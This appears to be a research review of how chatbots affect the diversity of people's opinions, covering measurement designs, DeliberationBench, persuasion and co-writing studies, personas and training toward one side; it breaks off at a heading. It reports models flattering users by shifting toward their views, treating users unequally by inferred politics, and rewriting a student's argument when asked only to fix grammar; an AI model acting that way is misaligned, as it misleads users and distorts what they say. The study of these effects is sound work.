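Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid homogenizing people's views and, by default, not share its own opinions on topics such as abortion. These aims are compatible if Claude withholds its opinions equally from all users. Claude Opus 4.8 did not do so equally, answering strong conservatives about ten times as often as other users. The constitution also advises Claude to imagine a thousand people sending the same message, but it doesn't specify how much the reply should change when their contexts differ.

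OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec. According to Timoneda, the December 2025 version covers political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), an article about the US midterm elections, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said ChatGPT should be objective by default and have no political bias in either direction. The spokesperson was responding to a test in which GPT-6.1 Sol, accessed through the developer interface, chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers about whom to vote for. The consumer app declined to choose, so testing the underlying model may not show what app users would read.

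OpenAI's and Anthropic's published tests of political bias vary the request instead of the person making it, so they don't cover the problem that a paired design measures. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions with different political slants. Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's published account of its even-handedness test specifies how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

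### One answer for everyone, or answers that adapt

The main argument for giving everyone the same answer is that users can't check for unequal treatment. A resident who gets a balanced reply can't tell that a neighbour got a partisan one. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu argue that chatbots shouldn't personalize answers when people ask for information. They suggest generating several answers and choosing by majority vote, which would make the result more stable.

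This is persuasive for facts, but on contested questions a majority vote would make homogenization worse. If 60% of a model's answers favour car-free streets, the majority among five answers will favour them about 68% of the time, and the majority among 25 about 85% of the time. Defenders of consistency can reply that the common answer doesn't have to take a side. Everyone could get the same fair account of all the reasonable positions, as Overton pluralism recommends. That account would serve someone who wants to understand the debate, but it would be less useful to someone who has to decide how to vote and wants help applying their own values.

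One reason for a model to adapt its recommendations to users is that their values differ. Two residents who agree on every fact about car-free streets can reasonably reach opposite conclusions because one cares most about quiet and the other about access. If a model gives both the same recommendation, that advice will not fit at least one of them. Adapting would also preserve some of the variety of views in the population, since people with different values would hear different recommendations.

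But if a model adapts by repeating people's views back to them, its answers vary only between people, and a resident may never hear the strongest objection to their own view. Adapting also depends on reading people correctly, and Claude accurately described the politics of fewer than half of the students. Asking people what they value is safer than inferring it from a label, and it lets them correct a mistake.

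As a compromise, a model could adapt its tone, examples and use of relevant facts to the user while keeping the range of views and the factual claims the same for everyone. A tester could check this by measuring coverage separately for each kind of user and comparing the results. Current models don't seem to limit their adaptation in this way reliably. Kelley and Riedl found that user profiles made nine models more emotionally supportive in general, but the effect on substance depended on the setting. When giving open-ended personal advice, the models became more willing to question how users framed their problems, while in debates they became more open to the user's position. In a longer test, one Qwen model abandoned its original position significantly more often when arguments drew on the user's supposed personal experience than when they were generic.

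## Testing whether users' own views become more alike

To find out whether a chatbot makes users' views more alike, a tester has to measure those views as well as the chatbot's answers. A chatbot can give every resident the same answer about car-free streets and leave them disagreeing as much as before, because they might ignore it or all shift equally in the same direction. Disagreement might even grow if the answer favors car-free streets and persuades supporters more than opponents. A chatbot that argues against each person's view gives different users different answers, but it could bring their views closer together.

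### Shift, spread and gap

Suppose two shopkeepers and two tenants rate their support for car-free streets from 0 to 10 before and after talking to a chatbot. The table shows four ways their ratings could change. In each case, the ratings move by an average of one point.

| Change | Shopkeepers | Tenants | Mean | Standard deviation | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 4 |
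| Everyone moves up a point | 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 6 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Everyone moves toward the middle | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Everyone moves away from the middle | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 5 | 3.16 | 6 |
| One shopkeeper and one tenant trade places | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 2 |

When everyone moves up a point, the chatbot has clearly influenced them, but their views are no more alike than before. The shift appears in the mean, but only the standard deviation shows whether the spread has narrowed. The average distance people move doesn't distinguish the four cases, because it is one point in all of them.

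The last row shows why the gap between groups needs its own measurement. The gap halves, but the residents disagree as much as before, because the disagreement is now mostly within each group. For two groups of equal size, the law of total variance gives

variance = (gap / 2)² + average variance within the groups

which is 4 + 1 before the chat and 1 + 4 after the trade.

As with a model's answers, the tester should calculate the spread for each question before averaging.

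A control group is necessary because people often answer a survey question differently the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot's effect on the spread is therefore the change in standard deviation among its users minus the change in the control group. The limits of the scale can still distort this estimate. If the chatbot pushed all four residents up by three points, the most supportive would stop at 10 instead of reaching 11, and the spread would appear to narrow only because the scale ends at 10.

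### DeliberationBench

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) ran a randomized experiment of this kind in *DeliberationBench*. They had 4,088 Americans rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, talk to one of six models, and rate the proposals again. The 65 proposals covered six topics in US policy, with proposals such as a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and cash grants of $1,000 a month, and six topics about how chatbots should behave. About three-quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.

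The proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts, and organizers survey them before and after. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting changes of opinion as a standard for legitimate influence, and they mainly wanted to see whether chatbots change minds in the same direction as deliberation does.

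The mean shifts on the 65 proposals tended to match those in the deliberative polls, but the travel group's shifts did not. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbot behaviour, and about 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views.

But people's views did not become more alike. After the conversations, the standard deviation was 0.11 points higher on the US policy questions and 0.10 higher on the chatbot questions, whereas deliberative polling had reduced it by 0.13. These changes are small. On a question with a standard deviation of 3 points, an increase of 0.11 would be less than 4%. The increase was statistically significant compared with people's earlier ratings, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore offers no evidence that chatbots homogenized opinion, and only weak evidence that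 they made it more varied.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't shrink either. It rose by 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, which is indistinguishable from no change, whereas it had fallen by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

#### Why the spread might not have fallen

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear would challenge them less than a neighbour with opposing politics. Other experiments have found that models shift toward their users, but this one did not test whether that explains the result. In a blog post about the project, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt write that they are "not sure".

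Other explanations are possible. Someone who has never thought about ranked-choice voting may start near the middle of the scale and take a side after learning about it. If enough people move to each side, the spread rises without any flattery. The opening message may also have mattered. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, people started with an editable message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. A chatbot might push its own view less in reply to this than to a request for a recommendation.

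One could test the sycophancy explanation by scoring how much each chatbot agreed with its user and checking whether agreement predicts movement away from the middle. Randomly assigning people to either a more agreeable or a less agreeable version of the same model would be a better test, because some people may draw more agreement from a chatbot than others.

The chats also differ from the deliberative polls in several ways. A ten-minute chat involves no briefing materials, expert panel or other citizens, and the polls took place years earlier with different people. The polls show that discussion can narrow differences of opinion on these questions, but comparing them with the chats doesn't show that chatbots prevented this narrowing.

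#### Six models with similar effects

The choice of model made little difference to how people's views changed. Hewitt and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 on each of the 12 topics. They found a significant difference on only one topic, US emissions targets, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But people rated conversations with DeepSeek well for accuracy and enjoyment, and rated those with GPT-5 lower.

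If this result holds, the views of millions of people could shift in much the same direction even if they use different chatbots. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the tests could easily have missed moderate differences between models.

### Chatbots instructed to bring people together

Chatbots can narrow differences of opinion when instructed to. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials in which GPT-4o tried to persuade Americans to choose the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Walter gave the model each person's starting opinion and fact-checked arguments for moving either side toward the middle.

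In the first trial, 811 people had up to six minutes to discuss US support for Ukraine. Those who talked to the moderating chatbot ended up about 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group. In this group, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while the gap in the control group did not change. Most people in both groups kept their original opinion. About a month later, 70% of participants answered the question again in what looked like an unrelated survey, and the effect on distance from the midpoint was still significant.

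The control chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion, so the 0.39 points measure the effect of moderation relative to validation, not to a neutral baseline. A comparison with people who had no conversation, or who talked to an ordinary chatbot, might give a different figure.

People can also move closer to the midpoint without moving closer to each other. If everyone starts at 6 or 7 and moves down a point, the differences between them stay the same. The narrower gap between liberals and conservatives is therefore better evidence that views converged.

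The second trial, on immigration, compared the chatbot with two alternatives. Some people talked to a human persuader, who would earn a $1 bonus for changing their mind, and others read the same list of arguments as plain text. Average distance from the midpoint fell in all three groups, although the fall was not significant among people who talked to a human persuader. Walter found no significant differences between the three methods, so reading the arguments may reduce that distance as much as a conversation does.

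In this second trial, Walter excluded people who started at the midpoint, 4. Some of those who remained were probably close to neutral and had picked 3 or 5 almost by chance. A few of them would choose 4 if asked again, but nobody had started at 4, so no one could move outward from it. Average distance can therefore fall even if no one is persuaded. The first trial accounts for this with a control group, but the second had no group that received no persuasion.

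#### When narrowing is welcome

Walter describes a smaller spread as less polarization, while someone worried about homogenization might describe the same number as a loss of diversity. The number alone can't show which description fits better, because it also matters whether people changed their minds for reasons they had a chance to examine, and whether any distinct view disappeared. Suppose residents who wanted no car-free streets and residents who wanted them everywhere all settle on exemptions for deliveries. They may have found a good compromise, but the agreement is more troubling if it came about because a chatbot's operator chose the middle option for them, even if that option is sensible.

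*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) examined group discussions of policies such as facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Some participants prepared by reflecting on the issue with an AI's guidance. Discussion narrowed the gap between the two most extreme opinions in a group under all conditions, but most after AI-guided reflection. This gap depends on only two people per group, so it can shrink even if no one else's opinion changes.

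### Models that move more than people do

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, reports that 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant. The percentages don't show whether people's views became more alike, as one might expect when a chatbot argues against everyone.

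A larger debate experiment found hardly any effect on people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Two groups spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which was told to argue against each person's starting view. For one of these groups, the model also had personal details such as the person's age, occupation and general opinions. A control group read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

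| Group | Average movement, people | Average movement, model |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The figures are in points on a five-point scale, regardless of direction. People who debated a chatbot did not change their views significantly more than those who read a statement. The model's position changed more, mostly toward that of the person it was debating. With the standard chatbot, the gap between person and model fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points.

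The researchers assigned GPT-4o an extreme starting position, so part of its shift may have been a return toward its usual answer rather than a response to the user's arguments. A control in which the model talked to someone who made no arguments would help distinguish the two.

A smaller gap between a person's views and a chatbot's answers doesn't imply that people's views are becoming more alike. If two people with opposing views each get their chatbot to agree with them, both gaps close, but the two people still disagree as much as before. Jiang, Guo and colleagues warn that this kind of accommodation could create a private echo chamber for each user.

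### What people write with a model's help

Surveys measure what people say they believe, but people often encounter each other's views in writing. A model can separately change a text's style, the stance it expresses and its author's belief. A shopkeeper might ask a chatbot to tidy up a letter against car-free streets. If the chatbot only makes the wording blander, it has changed the style. If it also makes the letter conclude that both sides have a point, it has changed the expressed stance too, though the shopkeeper may still oppose car-free streets just as strongly.

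#### Co-written essays

An early experiment found that essays became more alike mainly because of the text the model supplied. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on 10 topics. Writers worked alone, with the pretrained model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Those with a model could ask it to continue their text, then accept, edit or reject its suggestions. The models contributed about a third of the characters in the assisted essays.

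Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how many words the summaries of different essays on a topic shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8%, was statistically significant. This fits later evidence that post-training makes models' writing less varied.

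The parts that people typed themselves were no more alike than before, so there was no sign that the writers had begun to imitate the model, at least while writing essays that took about 15 minutes. Their published opinions could still become more alike if they kept accepting the model's sentences. The essays' key points are closer to expressed opinion than their vocabulary is, but nobody scored which side each essay took or asked the writers what they believed.

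*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), which concerns style, reports that AI suggestions made essays more similar among a group of Indian writers and among a group of American writers, by about the same amount in each.

#### Essays that stop taking a side

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, measured stance. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were 68.9% more likely to remain neutral than essays by people without access, which is a relative increase rather than one in percentage points.

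Access to the model was randomly assigned, but people with access chose how much to rely on it. The main comparison leaves out the 28 of these 55 people who had the model write little or none of their essay. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem, although it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

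Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that these essays fail to convey what their writers think. This is plausible, since heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but showing it would require knowing each writer's opinion before they wrote. Heavy users were still about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, so people may not object when a model changes what they appear to think.

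A second experiment avoids self-selection by having models and people revise the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three models, then embedded all the drafts and revisions. The students' revisions made small changes in many directions in the embedding space, while the models' revisions made larger changes in a common direction.

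Some of these edits changed the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues report a general drift toward support for self-driving cars.

Movement in a common direction, like that of the residents who all move up a point, changes the average essay but doesn't by itself make essays more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues also describe the revised essays as less diverse, which is more relevant to homogenization. However, embeddings mix stance with style, so it would be useful to know how many essays supported self-driving cars before and after each kind of edit. The experiment also gave no one the chance to reject edits, which a careful writer would do.

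The same study found a shift in real expert judgments, using peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review apparently written by a person and one apparently generated by a model. The generated reviews gave scores about one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the explanation that models reviewed better papers, but the result depends on a detector that can mistake one kind of review for the other.

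### Choices that an agent makes for someone

Personalization can keep people distinct from each other while making each person more predictable. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Basic B**** Effect*, using tastes instead of opinions. For each of 1,000 users, they had GPT-4o choose 50 times between two Facebook pages the user already followed. GPT-4o acted either as a generic agent with no information about the user or as a personalized agent given the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random choice from each pair.

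Distinctiveness measures how unpopular the chosen pages were, and topic variety measures how evenly one person's pages were spread over subjects such as sport and music. The table gives the change from the baseline in standard deviations.

| Agent | Distinctiveness between people | Topic variety within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Personalized | −0.08 | −0.31 |

In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and agents then chose on their behalf. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, while the personalized agent's were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive. But compared with random selections, the personalized agent reduced topic variety by 0.43 standard deviations and the generic agent by 0.12.

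A tester who looked only at differences between people would therefore prefer the personalized agent and miss its effect on each person's range. The same could happen with opinions. A chatbot that always gave a progressive the progressive answer would keep that user distinct from conservatives, but its answers would not reflect the issues on which the user might have disagreed with other progressives.

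These results show what agents would choose, but not what people come to like, because nobody had to use the agents' selections. Picking unpopular items is also a rough proxy for differing from other people, because an agent could recommend the same obscure film to everyone.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

If language models were making all writing uniform, the effect might appear in a field whose members use them heavily. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2026) examined 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, and found no general narrowing of style.

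Vocabulary within papers was 18.9% more varied in 2024–26 than in 2021–23, on a measure that adjusts for length, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. But a paper with a varied vocabulary can still resemble every other paper, just as models can write varied sentences after the same opening words. Most of these measures therefore don't test whether authors have become more alike.

The most direct test measures how often different papers share the same four-word sequence. Kosch and colleagues compared 25 papers at a time from each year and averaged the results over 60 random draws.

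| Years | Share of four-word sequences found in at least two papers |
|---|---|
| 2009–2020 | 0.37–0.41% |
| 2021–2025 | 0.42–0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

The rise was modest. It began three years before any CHI authors could have used widely available chatbots, and it had disappeared by 2026, when use was presumably highest. The measure counts a phrase found in two papers the same as one found in two hundred, so a few phrases could spread through the whole field without raising it much.

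The average paper's style changed a great deal, although shared phrasing barely did. Words grew longer, and the papers became harder to read. Use of "delve", a word often associated with ChatGPT, rose about ninefold between 2022 and 2024 and had returned to its earlier level by 2026. In an analysis of common words such as "of" and "the", usage shifted more between 2016 and 2026 than over any other ten-year span.

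Kosch and colleagues say their results contradict *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a loss of linguistic uniqueness, especially on Reddit and in academic writing. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Part of the evidence in *The Shrinking Landscape* is that the variance in complexity between news articles fell as the use of language models grew. For most measures, Kosch and colleagues report the median paper in each year, which doesn't show how much papers differ from each other. The two studies would be easier to compare if Kosch and colleagues also published the spread for each year.

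CHI also more than doubled in size between 2021 and 2026, attracted new authors and replaced its page limit with a word limit. These changes, which are unrelated to chatbots, could have hidden some narrowing or caused some of the shift in style.

Even a clear answer about style would not show whether researchers' conclusions or beliefs have become more alike. But writing with a model can affect beliefs. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which 1,506 people used a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they later reported believing. To test whether such an assistant also makes people's views more alike, a study could randomly assign who uses it, record writers' private views before they start, score the stance of each finished text, and record the writers' views again some weeks later.

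## Changing the model or the prompt and measuring again

A developer who finds that a model gives nearly everyone the same view can change the prompt or retrain the model. To check whether the change worked, a tester repeats the measurement with the same questions, wordings, user contexts, number of repeats and stance judge, and compares each part of the variation with its earlier value. Different changes should affect different parts. A higher temperature should increase variation between repeats, while better use of what a user has said should increase variation across users. Training a model to set out several positions should widen the range of positions within each answer, which a variance of stances doesn't measure.

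A pooled score can rise even if users don't get a wider range of views on any question. If a retrained model still gives every user the same view on each question but has switched sides on a few questions, variation between questions may increase and raise the pooled score.

The added variety also has to match views people hold. Suppose 50% of residents want to expand car-free streets, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to keep access for cars. The table gives invented results for a model before and after three remedies. The distance is the total variation distance from the residents' split.

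| Version | Expand | Exemptions | Keep access | Dig canals instead | Entropy (bits) | Residents' views covered | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.29 | 2 of 3 | 0.45 |
| Remedy 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 |
| Remedy 2 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.75 | 3 of 3 | 0.35 |
| Remedy 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 |

Remedy 3 has the highest entropy because half its answers propose something no resident wants. Remedy 1's answers come closest to the residents' proportions but never include the view held by one resident in five. Remedy 2's answers include that view, but rarely.

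### Personas, temperature and discussion

People who simulate opinions with language models often add detailed personas and elaborate interaction at the same time, so they can't tell which one helped. Yao varied them separately in *More Is Not More*, using seven models from seven companies and 100 questions that people had asked ChatGPT about subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems.

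There were five levels of persona detail, and the four levels with a persona described the same 20 invented people:

- no persona
- one sentence giving an occupation, such as elementary school teacher
- name, age, race, gender, occupation and location
- the same details plus education, income, religion, politics and family, in about 60 words
- all of this plus a life story of about 150 words

The model also answered in three formats. In the first, it answered once as each persona. In the second, interview-like format, it answered and then responded twice to "What else do you think about this topic?" In the third, five personas discussed the question over three rounds and could read each other's contributions.

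Another model split every response into separate opinions. Yao embedded these and calculated the average distance between pairs of opinions on the same question. The table shows that distance averaged over the six models that completed all 15 combinations.

| Persona | Single answers | Interview | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Occupation | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
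| Basic details | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| 60-word profile | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
| Life story | 0.684 | 0.730 | 0.717 |

A one-sentence occupation produced 78% to 94% of the total gain from no persona to a life story. Adding a name, age, race and location often lowered the distance slightly. Llama was an exception with single answers, where the further details added about as much as the occupation.

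Models also expressed fewer opinions when given personas. With single answers, the number of opinions per question fell from 338 without a persona to 204 with a life story. But in samples of equal size, the life-story opinions covered 13–61% more categories.

Human judgments weakly support the same conclusion. In 84 comparisons of single responses, people found the occupation response broader 38% of the time and the basic-details response broader 29% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. They also tended to find occupation responses broader than life-story responses, whereas life stories scored higher on embedding distance for most models. People were told not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint, but such detail may well increase the embedding distance.

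#### What the distance mixes together

Yao calculated the distance within each question, so differences between questions can't inflate it. But the distance combines variety within a response, differences between personas, and chance. With one response per persona and question, nobody can separate differences between personas from chance.

Some of the questions also ask for only one side of an issue. One asks what is wrong with capitalism, and another asks for an argument that image generators do not steal art. For these questions, a larger distance means more varied reasons rather than more varied stances.

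A persona also differs from a user. If a chatbot silently adopted a random occupation in each conversation, a resident asking about car-free streets might get a teacher's answer, and a neighbour might get a plumber's. For them, this would be repeat variation, because the answer would not depend on who they are.

#### Cheap changes to the prompt

Yao also tried four simpler changes with single answers and no persona. Averaged over the models tested, they added this much to the distance:

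| Change | Added distance |
|---|---|
| Occupation, for comparison | 0.064 |
| One of five personality descriptions | 0.025 |
| "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" | 0.007 |
| Temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | 0.002 |
| A list of ways in which respondents vary, such as age and income | 0.002 |

Yang and colleagues found that temperature had a large effect on ideas for using a rope, but they raised it from 0.3 to 1, and their responses were short. Both differences could explain why Yao found a smaller effect. If a model giving one-word answers says "yes" 80% of the time at temperature 1, it says "yes" 88% of the time at 0.7 and 99% at 0.3, so most of the narrowing happens below the range Yao tested.

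Asking a follow-up question was more useful than any of the four. Without a persona, the interview raised the distance by 0.052, nearly as much as an occupation did. Users can do this themselves by asking a chatbot what else it thinks.

#### Different designs, different opinions

Yao then compared the opinions each interaction format produced. When interviews and group discussions used the same five personas, about 79% of the opinion clusters appeared in one format with no close match in the other. Random halves of the single answers without a persona differed by about 30%, so Yao attributes the remaining difference, roughly 50 percentage points, to the formats and recommends combining them.

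The true effect is probably smaller. Opinions generated with personas are more spread out than those generated without them, so two runs of the same design could easily leave more than 30% of clusters unmatched. A fairer baseline would repeat one design with the same five personas and compare the two runs.

Group discussion also reduced the benefit of personas. Going from no persona to a life story increased the number of opinion categories by 82% in interviews and 46% in single answers, but only 15% in discussions. In a test with one DeepSeek model, telling the personas to disagree raised the number of opinions per question from 72 to 120 but didn't spread them further apart, and telling them to contribute new viewpoints made the opinions less spread out.

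#### Whether the new opinions match people's

As Yao points out, these measures could reward implausible or irrelevant opinions, and they don't show whether views that are common in a population are also common in the answers. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, using book reviews, which contain many opinions but seldom about policy. They grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews of each book into themes, then checked how many themes appeared in model-written reviews and in what proportions. They set aside another 500 human reviews of each book for comparison.

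The experiments used plain prompts, a temperature of 1.5 and personas. Some combinations of model and prompt came close to covering the full range of themes, but rarer themes remained underrepresented. These prompts resemble remedy 2 in the car-free streets example. A person who reads only one answer would still be unlikely to see a minority view.

### Verbalized sampling

In 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which involves prompting a model for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. A program can then draw one of them at random. For example, a model might favour expansion 95% of the time when asked directly about car-free streets. If the prompt requested three answers with probabilities, the model might list expansion at 0.5, exemptions at 0.3 and no change at 0.2, and random draws would give different users different answers.

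Verbalized sampling was developed mainly for creative writing and other open-ended tasks, so the evidence on opinions is indirect. The closest evidence is Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could describe the split in public opinion more accurately than it reproduced that split when answering as individual people. But their survey questions supplied the answer options, whereas in verbalized sampling the model has to generate them. It could leave out a minority view or give it a made-up probability.

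A tester has to measure what the user sees. If the chatbot shows the whole list, each answer covers more views, as when models write deliberately varied essays in one reply. If a program draws one answer from the list, answers vary more when the question is repeated, but each user still reads a single view. Yao's experiment did not include verbalized sampling, so the effect of verbalized sampling can't be compared directly with that of an occupation.

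### Training toward one side

Training changes the model itself, unlike prompting. To study its effects, Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models toward one side of a disagreement and tested them as training progressed.

They had a theoretical reason to expect trouble, because reward training multiplies a model's original odds by the raters' odds raised to the power β, and β grows as the tie to the original model loosens. Suppose a model starts out arguing for car-free streets only 20% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer that answer. The odds after training are

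0.25 × (55/45)^β

The share of the model's answers that favor car-free streets is 23% when β is 1, 65% when β is 10, and 97% when β is 25. The raters' slim preference is the same in all three cases, but raising β reverses the model's original leaning and nearly eliminates the other answer.

#### Six cultural dimensions

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions on which cultures differ:

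- deference to authority
- individual or group interests
- tolerance of uncertainty
- achievement or quality of life
- long-term or short-term benefits
- indulgence or restraint

One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, which gave 12 copies per model and training method. They tested the copies on questions held out of training, including every question about work and family.

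They measured three things:

- The default is how often the model chooses the trained side when the prompt requests no perspective.
- Steerability is the share of questions on which it chooses the right answer for either side when told which side to take.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer belongs to which side, without having to adopt either.

The results for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning were stark.

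| | Before training | After one-sided training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50% is an average over copies trained in opposite directions, so it doesn't mean the original model was neutral. The damage was nearly the same on questions about work and family, which suggests that the training changed a general preference rather than memorized answers.

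The default and steerability need separate tests because versions of a model with similar defaults can differ widely in steerability. Dierking and colleagues used another method, direct preference optimization, to train GPT-4.1 mini at several strengths. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every strength, but the model remained steerable on more than 80% of questions at the weakest strength and on fewer than 25% at the strongest.

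They also trained a reward model on conflicting labels. At the highest β, Llama's default was on the favoured side for 92% of questions when all the labels agreed, 93% when a quarter pointed the other way, and 70% when 45% did. A dissenting quarter made no real difference, and a nearly even split weakened the shift but didn't prevent it. Each question had only one label, so the labels conflicted across questions, not between people judging the same question.

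#### A failure to recognize the other side

A model might fail to take a requested side because it can't identify which answer belongs to that side, or because it can identify the answer but doesn't give it. Dierking and colleagues found that the failures were mostly of the first kind. Models' ability to identify a side's answer and their ability to be steered toward it usually declined together, and steering rarely worked on questions where they couldn't identify the answer.

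They then trained the one-sided Llama models only to recognize which answer matched a described principle. This training restored steerability to 95%, while the default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Users who gave no perspective would therefore get much the same answer as before, but they could get the other side by asking for it.

Lost recognition may not be the whole explanation. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the repair may have partly taught the model how to handle that kind of prompt. The one-sided models could also still argue for positions that they almost never picked in the multiple-choice test. When they had to argue against the trained side in their own words, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully takes the requested side.

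The link between steerability and recognizing both sides was even weaker on survey questions. Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before training, the model was steerable on 46% of held-out questions but recognized both sides on only 13%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%. The repair still raised steerability, to 66%.

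The repair has side effects that a tester should check for. On the cultural questions, 87% of the repaired models' free-text answers were usable on average, but only 21% were in one of the 12 copies. In another copy, the default went back to the untrained side on most questions.

#### Spectrum Tuning

A developer could also try to preserve steerability from the start. In earlier work cited by Dierking and colleagues, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues found that released chat models were less steerable than their pretrained versions across a wide range of tasks. They proposed Spectrum Tuning, a form of post-training meant to improve both steerability and coverage of the range of valid answers. In some of its tasks, a model sees a few of one person's answers and has to predict other answers from that person.

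This kind of training should mainly increase variation across users, since it teaches the model to use information about a particular person. A tester would have to check that it doesn't also teach the model to repeat people's views back to them when they ask for advice.

### Setting a target for the mix of views

Repairing steerability doesn't help people who never ask for another perspective. For the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to reward training. The developer chooses a target q, the proportions in which different perspectives should appear, and the penalty grows as the model's answers move away from it. For two perspectives with a constant reward for each, the best solution is

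P(A) / P(B) = (P₀(A) / P₀(B))^(η / (β + η)) × (q(A) / q(B))^(β / (β + η)) × exp((βη / (β + η)) × (r(A) − r(B)))

where P₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward, and a smaller η holds the model closer to the target. Take the model that starts at 20% in favour of car-free streets, with β at 25 and a target of 50–50. Without the second penalty, it ends at 97% in favour. With η at 10 it ends at 74%, and with η at 1 it ends at 53%. However large β becomes, a perspective with a place in the target never disappears entirely, although it can become rare if η or the gap in reward is large.

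Within each perspective, the penalty keeps the proportions of different answers the same as under ordinary reward training. In theory, a developer can therefore change only how often each perspective appears and keep the improvements in quality.

#### Stance-distribution matching

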